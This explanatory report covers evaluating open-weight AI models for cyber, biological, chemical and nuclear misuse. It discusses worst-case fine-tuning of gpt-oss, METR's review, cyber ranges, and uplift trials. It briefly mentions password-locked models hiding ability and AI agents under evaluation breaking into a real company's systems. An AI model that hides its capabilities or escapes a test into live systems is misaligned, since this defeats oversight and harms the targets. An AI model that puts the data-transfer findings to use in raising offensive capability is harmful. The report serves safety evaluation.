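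The cause of a result this close to zero is hard to identify. The training set was small, with many cryptography puzzles and no examples of real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Better data might have helped. However, most of the failures the team saw were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early. More hacking material would not obviously fix these problems. There is now more evidence on whether larger amounts of security training would.

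The cyber finding also became outdated quickly because o3 was its only comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Although gpt-oss itself did not change in those months, an attacker who fine-tunes it today can use demonstrations from far stronger models than the precursor of o3. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models recovered more of their hidden ability when the demonstrations came from a stronger source.

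### METR's review and the decisive test

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In its October 2025 account, METR reports that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17, although METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers.

OpenAI considered the reviewers' recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, but METR says its conclusions did not change. The reviewers first saw results from fine-tuning o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

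Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI was using four biology tests at the time, and o3 had already passed the expert bar on all of them except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could well decide whether it counted as High. METR urged OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA. In response, OpenAI added the set of protocols with planted errors, which it made by having o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet.

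Training a model on tasks similar to a test will probably raise its score above its real skill. When evaluators want to show that a model lacks an ability, that error is on the cautious side, because failure after practising almost the same task is better evidence of inability than failure without practice. For ProtocolQA itself, METR's recommendation clearly made the test more demanding.

It gave little support to the wider claim. Finding an error in an ordinary protocol is only one of many skills an attacker needs. The practice material may also have been too easy, since o3, which wrote the errors, scores only 39 per cent on ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench offers a partial check on overfitting, because its protocols were not online. Training on the full set of biology data raised the TroubleshootingBench score by 1.1 points and the ProtocolQA score by 2.6. Both gains are so small that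 there is little improvement to attribute to either skill or overfitting.

Another reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. This was the cautious choice for a test that o3 had not passed, but it meant that a lot depended on 108 questions.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High and considers that request only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Outsiders know that gpt-oss scored 28 on ProtocolQA but don't know what score would have changed the decision.

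### Would hazardous data have changed the decision?

OpenAI can reasonably argue that a training run much better than an attacker's could make up for somewhat worse data. Few attackers can match OpenAI's reinforcement-learning system, its experts or its experience with its own models. Wallace and colleagues add that some of the training sets took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have.

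The conclusion would fail if the proxy greatly understated the effect of hazardous data. The biology data raised the ProtocolQA score by 2.6 points, from 25.6 to 28.2. Hazardous data would have had to add 16.4 points, about six times as much, to reach the median expert's score of 42, and about eleven times as much to reach the higher expert bar of 54.

| Assumed ratio of proxy gain to hazardous gain | Projected ProtocolQA score after hazardous training |
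|---|---|
| 0.67 | 29.5 |
| 0.30 | 34.3 |
| 0.16 | 41.9 |
| 0.09 | 54.5 |

The first row uses the ratio that Kaunismaa and colleagues found for the nearest subfield in chemistry. With a proxy that good, hazardous data would hardly have affected the decision. But language and genome experiments have both produced ratios below 0.16. The calculation also starts from a gain that could be mostly noise. And it covers only ProtocolQA, where hazardous data has no special advantage because the protocols are ordinary, so the gain that matters would appear on tasks that the test leaves out.

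So the serious objection is that OpenAI reported no run on hazardous data to check the proxy against. Wallace and colleagues suggest that adding back the documents their filter had removed could produce further gains. OpenAI presumably still had those documents or could have collected them again. Fine-tuning the model on them, on the company's own secure computers, would have begun to fill the lower left cell. The risk of a leak was a real reason for caution, but the team had already made dangerous variants of the model and kept them private.

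The tests may also have been limited by the effort put into them. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low-to-moderate effort that did not include a research programme on eliciting biology skills. He did not accept that the tests ruled out High, and estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that the model would in retrospect meet the definition. He still tentatively supported the release because he thought its longer-term benefits outweighed the harm, though he estimated that it might lead to about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and his support for the release did not depend on the inability argument.

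OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded some routes to harm. METR notes that its review did not consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Anyone could then download that model and start from a much higher level of capability. The start-up would have a commercial reason to collect the data, so the difficulty of obtaining it would not protect against this route.

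### What others have disclosed

According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama 3 estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the released model, but a determined attacker would use a modified version. As late as March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no tests comparable to OpenAI's by other frontier developers, so there was apparently no other list of training sources to compare with OpenAI's.

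Some developers publish risk ratings. The model card *Muse Glimmer 30B*, for an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, covers chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks. For an open-weight model, a rating is useful only if readers know whether the evaluators fine-tuned the model first, and on what data. Evaluators could arrive at the same rating after giving the released version a few prompts or after weeks of training on expert data.

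Independent evaluators have mostly been more open about refusals than about training. In a later report on a pre-release model, SecureBio used the same four biology tests that it had run on gpt-oss and compared the results with other models' scores, corrected for refusals. Two of those models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, declined between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on some tests but did better than the new model on the questions they answered. Scoring only the answered questions takes less work than building a refusal-free baseline, but it could mislead if the questions a model declines are harder or easier than the rest.

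Academic groups such as O'Brien et al. and Black et al. have disclosed the most about their fine-tuning data. But their models and tests were much further from a real product than OpenAI's, and no release decision depended on the results.

A developer could disclose much more than OpenAI did without publishing anything an attacker could use. It could give the size and share of each training source, say which sources experts consider close to hazardous data, and report the gain from each source separately. For gpt-oss, even one extra row of results, for a model trained without the Gryphon set, would have given some idea of whether the most sensitive data made a difference.

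## Cyber: proxies close to the real task

Cybersecurity proxies can closely resemble a real attack for both technical and legal reasons. Attackers target ordinary software, so an evaluator can install the same program with the same flaws on computers cut off from the internet, then give a model the tools that professional testers use.

Success is also easy to check. The evaluator hides a random string where only someone in control of the machine can read it, and a program compares the model's answer with the original. No expert has to judge whether the attack would have worked. Because a program can score thousands of attempts, the method suits reinforcement learning as well as testing.

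### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are the most common practice targets but the least realistic, because each is a self-contained puzzle that mostly tests one skill, and the player knows a solution exists. Many are available, and in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 of them, from competitions held between 2011 and 2025, into training environments for AI agents.

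Known-vulnerability tasks use flaws that people have already found in real software. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. An attacker would face the same software, but the test gives the model the flaw instead of making it search for one.

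Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are the most realistic proxies. AISI built The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own ranges because the challenges were too simple, were unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

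This order of realism is only approximate. A range is closer to a real attack in length and planning, but the flaws planted in it may be much easier to exploit than a flaw in Chrome.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 486 records of successful attempts at their challenges. They then scored it on three other sets of capture-the-flag challenges, after removing the few training challenges that overlapped with them. They compared it with a model from *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained on synthetic records made without a running system to attack.

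| Test (per cent solved) | Before training | After 486 real records | After 9,464 synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school challenges | 65.9 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| University challenges | 4.7 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Professional challenges | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| All challenges together | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Both kinds of training carried over to new challenges. The professional set has only 40 tasks, though, so a gain of 12.5 points means about five more solved. Synthetic records could substitute for real ones, but the model needed almost 20 times as many for a similar overall gain. The synthetic and real records also differed in other ways, so this ratio is a rough guide at best.

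The score rose almost linearly as Zhuo and colleagues added records, with no sign of levelling off at 486. By contrast, gpt-oss barely improved after training on 264 challenges. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, whereas Zhuo and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, which probably had more to gain from any practice at using tools over many steps.

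Training in a neighbouring field helped models of this size much less. *CyberGym* (2025) tested agents on known flaws in real software. Three models fine-tuned to repair ordinary software bugs each solved at most 2.0 per cent of its tasks, although they did well on a standard bug-fixing test. GPT-5 solved 22.0 per cent when allowed to reason at length and 7.7 per cent with minimal reasoning. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, we can't calculate how much the bug-fixing training helped, but it did not make these models good at exploiting flaws.

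In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely how far security training carries over. Their agent starts with an ordinary user account on a Linux computer and has to gain full control of the machine. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on computer-generated practice machines covering ten families of weakness, and kept the specific details of the final test out of the training data. The model attempted each of the final test's 12 scenarios ten times.

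| Scenarios in the final test | Successful attempts after training |
|---|---|
| Ten from families in the training data, with new details | 100 of 100 |
| One with no close match in training, which the untrained model already solved | 10 of 10 |
| One from a family the team had withheld | 2 of 10 |

Overall success rose from 40.8 to 93.3 per cent, and all the remaining failures were in the withheld family. In each failure, the model identified the weakness but could not fully exploit it. Normann and colleagues suggest that the model had too little knowledge of that family before training. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, solved the same scenario ten times out of ten without this training, which supports their explanation.

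The pattern resembles the one in language models filtered for biology, where practice did not make up for missing knowledge. But it rests on a single scenario, and the team did not train a copy on the withheld family, which would have supplied the denominator of a transfer ratio. An evaluator could do this fairly cheaply, since the original training cost an estimated $121.

In Normann and colleagues' tests, the apparent gain from training depended on how detailed the instructions were. It was under 50 points with the detailed instructions and at least 66 with the shortest, because the untrained model's score fell from about 42 to 22 per cent while the trained model's stayed between 88 and 92. During reinforcement learning, success on unseen practice machines also peaked and then declined, even though success on the training machines stayed high. An evaluator who watched only the training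 score could therefore end up testing a worse version of the model.

### Short tasks and long attacks

Neither team scored its trained agents on a simulated network. Evidence on whether skill at short tasks carries over to long attacks comes from tests of finished models, mostly by AISI.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports both kinds of score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps.

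Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short exercises. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview now succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The difference between the two models could be due to chance, but both succeeded far less often than their results on the short tasks might suggest. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

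Models with equal scores on short tasks can also reach different points in a long one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the range than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5.

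AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The security company Irregular considers the second problem common, and its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail to combine such tasks or recover from their own mistakes.

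Length alone could explain much of the difference between short and long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each, with the same chance of success every time.

| Version of the model (invented numbers) | Success at one step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free baseline | 90% | 3% |
| After proxy training | 93% | 10% |
| After hazardous training | 98% | 52% |

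The transfer ratio is 3/8, or about 0.38, on single steps and about 0.13 on the whole attack. An evaluator who used only short tasks would see a difference of 5 points between the two kinds of training, although one makes the complete attack five times as likely to succeed as the other does. Real attacks are less regular than this. TechInformed notes that the steps in The Last Ones take different amounts of work and that the later ones need more specialist knowledge. Models can also often retry a failed step. But small gains in reliability will usually matter more in a long attack than they appear to in a short test.

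The compute allowed during a test also affects the comparison. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Larger budgets substantially improved the cyber results, and newer models generally scored higher with them. A test that stops early could therefore miss a gain from fine-tuning that appears only in long runs. In the cyber tests, the models also received feedback on whether they had completed the task, which real attackers sometimes have to work out for themselves.

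A test that models nearly always pass can't measure transfer, because hazardous training has no room to raise the score. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a test can become this easy. In an earlier RAND study, people using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours to try. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

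### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI has since built harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model starts without a login to the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

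GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, and had the best result in the comparison that The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports, but it failed every time on a harder simulated network. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the harder network in every completed run.

The two ranges may test partly different abilities. AISI reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, a kind of behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Capture-the-flag challenges have solutions that someone designed, so training on them may do little to help a model find a route that nobody planned. An evaluator who wants to make claims about hardened networks should therefore include tasks without a planted solution, at least in the test and preferably in the training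 proxy too.

### What a sealed network leaves out

The lack of defenders is probably the largest remaining difference from a real attack. The Last Ones has none and doesn't penalize the model for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy runs automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responds to an attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

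Training proxies usually share this omission. If noisy and quiet attacks earn the same reward, training doesn't favor stealth. A model might learn stealth from private records of real intrusions into defended networks, which are perhaps the closest thing in cybersecurity to hazardous data that evaluators can't easily get. If so, a proxy built from public exercises could work well for attacks on unguarded systems but poorly for attacks where the intruder has to stay hidden.

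Real targets are also messier than Zero Energy, which has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. Its designers had to turn off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) found that unfamiliar problems are harder for models even in capture-the-flag challenges. They tested ten commercially available models, none as recent as Astra, on ten realistic challenges. The best model completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average. It did well on common types of challenge and worst where it had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long period.

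Real operations can also last much longer than these test tasks. The longest task in AISI's short set takes a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and The Last Ones takes about 20. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that a full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. In that time, defenders may repair a flaw or remove the intruder's access, which would force the model to start again.

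Not all of these differences make real attacks harder. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. An attacker who doesn't care which company to hit can also try many and attack the easiest, so failure against one strong simulated network is little evidence that such an attacker would fail. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into a real company's systems, which is direct evidence that skills shown in tests can work on live systems.

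Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to tests, but acknowledge that this is complex and expensive and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. When comparing training data, an evaluator can manage this dependence by testing the proxy-trained model and the model trained on hazardous data against the same defenders. A difference in their scores is then more likely to come from the training.

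### Kimi K3: a possible natural experiment

If a strong general model happened to be trained on data containing few cyberattacks, its scores would give some idea of how far harmless training carries over. Kimi K3 may be such a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 and later made it open-weight. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading US models. In the table, the US models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's zero for full control come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

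| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so refusals probably don't explain the gap.

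The Decoder calls Kimi K3's general scores strong but does not report them. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a model that was somewhat behind in everything would also score lower on cyber tests. The case is a natural experiment only if Kimi K3 is much further behind in cybersecurity than in programming, science and other general work.

The missing-data explanation is based on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder suggests that such data would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. Kimi K3 would then have learned the general skills without the offensive ones.

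This remains a hypothesis. The Decoder argues that the assessment supports it, since the US models showed their full cyber ability only with their safeguards off. But that result doesn't show what Moonshot used for training. Even if the accusation is true, Kimi K3 could have learned about attacks from published security research elsewhere in its training data.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* instead suggests that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long operations. The model did well on short technical tasks, including several that involved exploiting software, and was good at adapting published attacks to new conditions. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve one of its multi-stage scenarios, but it completed none of the hardest research tasks on real targets.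 Lower reliability over long operations would explain the results on The Last Ones better than those on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the software in any of the 41 tasks.

An ordinary lag is also possible. AISI had already found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and judged it to be behind the leading US models. The latest comparison was also limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted the newer model, the institutes ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

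A transfer ratio compares gains from the same starting model. Kimi K3's 32 per cent on ExploitBench and the US models' 76 per cent are final scores of different models, so dividing one by the other, which gives 0.42, does not produce a transfer ratio. If the missing-data explanation is right, general training enabled Kimi K3 to get halfway through a simulated network attack but never to gain full control on ExploitBench. Harmless data would then be a reasonable proxy for the easier parts of an attack but a poor one for the hardest.

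Because Kimi K3's weights are public, researchers could directly test whether missing examples or poor reliability better explains its lag. They could fine-tune one copy on offensive security exercises and another on an equal amount of long, harmless computer work, then score both on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. If only the first copy caught up quickly, that would favor missing examples, while similar progress in the second would favor poor reliability.

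## Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons: where proxies stop short

In cybersecurity, an evaluator can install the software an attacker would target and have a program check whether the attack worked. Evaluators have no equally convenient test for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Harmless science still overlaps a good deal with weapons work, but how much depends on the field.

Proxies in different fields can be compared on four points: how much of the necessary knowledge the harmless material contains, how closely its procedures match those of the dangerous task, how much that task depends on hands-on skill, and whether an evaluator can check success. The entries below are rough judgements, and cyber is included for reference.

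| Field | Shared knowledge | Shared procedure | Hands-on skill | Checking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (reference) | High, since attackers and defenders study the same flaws | High, since practice systems run real software | Little | Cheap and automatic, except for evading defenders |
| Biology | High for methods, lower for particular pathogens | High, since harmless organisms need many of the same techniques | A lot | Possible with harmless organisms, but takes weeks in a laboratory |
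| Chemistry | High for reactions and purification, lower for the other stages of an attack | Fairly high, if the attacker has a proper laboratory | A lot | Slow and expensive, so most tests grade text |
| Nuclear | Limited to public physics and engineering | Low | A lot, spread across a large workforce | Needs experts with security clearance, even to grade text |

### What biology tests measure

People growing cells for a vaccine use mostly the same techniques as people growing them for a weapon. Both have to keep the cells free of contamination, handle tiny volumes accurately, and work out why an experiment failed. Harmless laboratory work is therefore a good proxy for general method. It is a worse proxy for facts about a particular pathogen, and it covers little of what an attacker would have to do outside the laboratory.

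Three public tests come up repeatedly in developers' reports, and each covers a different part of this overlap.

WMDP tests knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Li and colleagues, who designed it, argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score doesn't show that the model can combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

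The team also compared the public biology questions with 122 others that they had removed as too sensitive to publish and kept as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, before and after a treatment meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Few other test proxies have had a check like this, and the result is encouraging. But both sets use the same four-choice format, so any skill at guessing would raise both scores. The team also didn't fine-tune a model on harmless biology, which might raise the public score without changing the private one.

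ProtocolQA, which was very important in the gpt-oss decision, tests troubleshooting. The original is multiple-choice, and OpenAI made it harder by asking for short written answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took OpenAI's version, and their median score was 42 per cent.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the 107 questions that don't need an image. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others, so guessing rarely works. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on these questions. The best of the 13 open models that Reflection AI compared scored 56.4 per cent.

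These tests are hard even for people who work in laboratories, so a model that outscores them can't necessarily do their job. The expert score also depends heavily on the version of the test. On an earlier set of 350 virology questions, many with images, OpenAI reports a human average of 40 per cent, nearly twice the figure for the VCT's text questions.

Reflection AI's results also show that models can compare very differently when a test moves closer to the dangerous subject. Its own model, Beam, trailed Kimi K3 by about 11 points on a test of routine molecular biology but scored slightly higher on the VCT. On a third test, about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, Beam came first of the 13 models, although it was eighth in routine molecular biology. Some of this is noise, since each test had only 100 to 200 questions. Still, an evaluator who used only the general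 test would have ranked Beam well below its place on the pathogen test.

Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on these three tests, so some of the lower scores may reflect refusals and not missing knowledge.

Test designers have tried to get closer to real laboratory work, though their tests all still end with a written answer. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues had scientists plant errors in physical steps that written protocols often describe poorly. *K-Bench* (2026) describes another test, BenchBench-Protocol, whose tasks come from changes that working scientists made to published protocols. These tasks lack a clean answer key because a protocol can often be improved in several ways.

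### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a working laboratory, that tested whether people can use what models tell them. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

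The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The team had chosen the models for their scores on tests that included ProtocolQA and the VCT, so the trial is a fairly direct check on what those scores mean in practice.

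The five tasks used a virus common in gene therapy to imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series of steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

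The difference on the core sequence is one person and could easily be chance. Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference, and that row leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Participants with models got further on average. When the team split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

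The novices got much less practical help from AI than people had predicted. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, compared with 12 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming an even larger difference, 40 per cent against 19. High test scores had apparently raised people's expectations.

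The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, however. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants also had easier conditions than an attacker would, because the laboratory was already equipped and they didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

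In the two-by-two table of training data and tests, the trial falls between a written test and the target task. It is much more realistic than a list of questions, but it is still a test proxy because the virus was harmless. It doesn't test training proxies, because nobody fine-tuned the models.

### Chemistry: plausible text and hidden errors

Chemical weapons work overlaps with ordinary chemistry because the pharmaceutical and pesticide industries also make toxic or reactive compounds, purify them and scale up production. University courses teach the underlying reactions. Li and colleagues divide making and using a chemical weapon into getting materials, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment. Ordinary chemistry covers synthesis and purification well, but covers the other three stages less well.

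Even for synthesis, textbooks are written for supplied and regulated laboratories. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would usually have to work outside one, where it is harder to buy chemicals and control reaction conditions. A model trained on ordinary chemistry could therefore give advice that is correct for a university laboratory but of little use to an attacker. Neither harmless data nor a test that assumes the same laboratory conditions would reveal this.

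A program can check the answer to many chemistry problems, such as the structure of a reaction's product, but it can't easily check whether a long written procedure would work. A chemist could test a procedure for a harmless compound by following it, but this takes time and money for every answer, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts. Nobody would follow a procedure for a dangerous compound just to score a model. For these reasons, evaluators mostly grade the written answer without testing it.

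In chemistry, one wrong step can ruin the product, so an answer that is right in nearly every detail may be useless. Graders can miss such errors. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in chemistry answers, a grader that checked for expected technical terms lowered the score for only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes, and one that compared answers part by part did so for 50.9 per cent.

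A grader that misses all kinds of error equally often shrinks the measured gains from proxy data and hazardous data by the same factor. The transfer ratio stays the same, though it becomes harder to measure. The measured ratio is wrong when proxy data corrects mainly the errors that graders catch. In the invented example below, each version of a model writes 100 procedures, and the grader catches every obvious error but no subtle ones.

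| Version of the model (invented numbers) | Procedures that work | With an obvious error | With only subtle errors | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free baseline | 10 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| After proxy training | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| After hazardous training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Both kinds of training raise the grader's scores by 30 points, which gives a transfer ratio of 1. The true ratio is 10/50, or 0.2. Proxy training has made the procedures look more professional, but most of those that newly pass the grader still don't work. Kaunismaa and colleagues' ratio of about two thirds for closely related chemistry also comes from graded text, so it could be wrong in the same way.

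Evaluators can check for this problem by planting known errors, both obvious and subtle, in harmless procedures and reporting how many of each kind the grader catches. It would also help to have chemists carry out a small random sample of the harmless procedures that the grader passed.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the grading problem but measure less. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model it tested beat the human expert score of 43.3 per cent on WMDP's chemistry questions, and concludes that knowledge useful for chemical weapons could be readily accessible through current models. The scores show that models know a lot of relevant chemistry. But whether this makes a weapon easier to build depends on what a person could already find and do without a model, which the questions don't measure.

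Text that looks convincing may also be wrong or incomplete. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers asked versions of their open-weight model with refusals removed how to make weapons at home. The answers looked realistic, but none that they examined was sufficient on its own or went beyond what was already on the web.

#### Expert ratings and actual help

Human experts can judge a whole plan better than an automatic grader, but a high rating doesn't show that the model made a difference. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model made a difference for 527 non-experts. Participants wrote attack plans in a controlled exercise, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and others with only an ordinary search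 engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

The study counted a result as "material uplift" only if the model improved at least one measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one.

| Field | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
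|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Expert ratings for the chemical and radiological fields were almost identical, so an evaluator who relied on them would have treated the two fields alike. Yet only the plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, met the standard for uplift. One possible reason is that people could find more of the relevant chemistry with a search engine. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat test no longer found material uplift in the radiological field.

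Expert grading is expensive and imperfect too. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another joined when their scores differed too much. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' estimates of success were not tested. The study also compared people with and without access to a model, not models with different training. To measure how well a training proxy works, evaluators would have to repeat the study with a proxy-trained model and one trained on hazardous data.

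### Nuclear weapons: public physics and scarce materials

Public physics and engineering courses cover chain reactions and civilian reactors but not detailed weapon design, which is classified. The gap between public and hazardous material is wider than in biology, where much of the worrying material is in open journals. Training a model on public nuclear engineering might improve its general physics, but an outsider can't tell how much of the missing design knowledge it could then work out, because the people qualified to judge may not say.

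The same secrecy affects the tests. In biology, Li and colleagues could compare their public questions with a set they had withheld. A similar comparison for nuclear weapons would need classified questions and graders with security clearances, so only a government or an approved contractor could run it.

For most would-be nuclear attackers, though, obtaining the material is probably a bigger obstacle than finding written information. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial plants, specialised equipment and many trained people, none of which a fine-tuned model provides. *Apertus 1.5* excludes nuclear weapons from its tests because of the difficulty of obtaining the components, assembling them and preparing the weapon for delivery. It adds that such tests still matter for frontier models.

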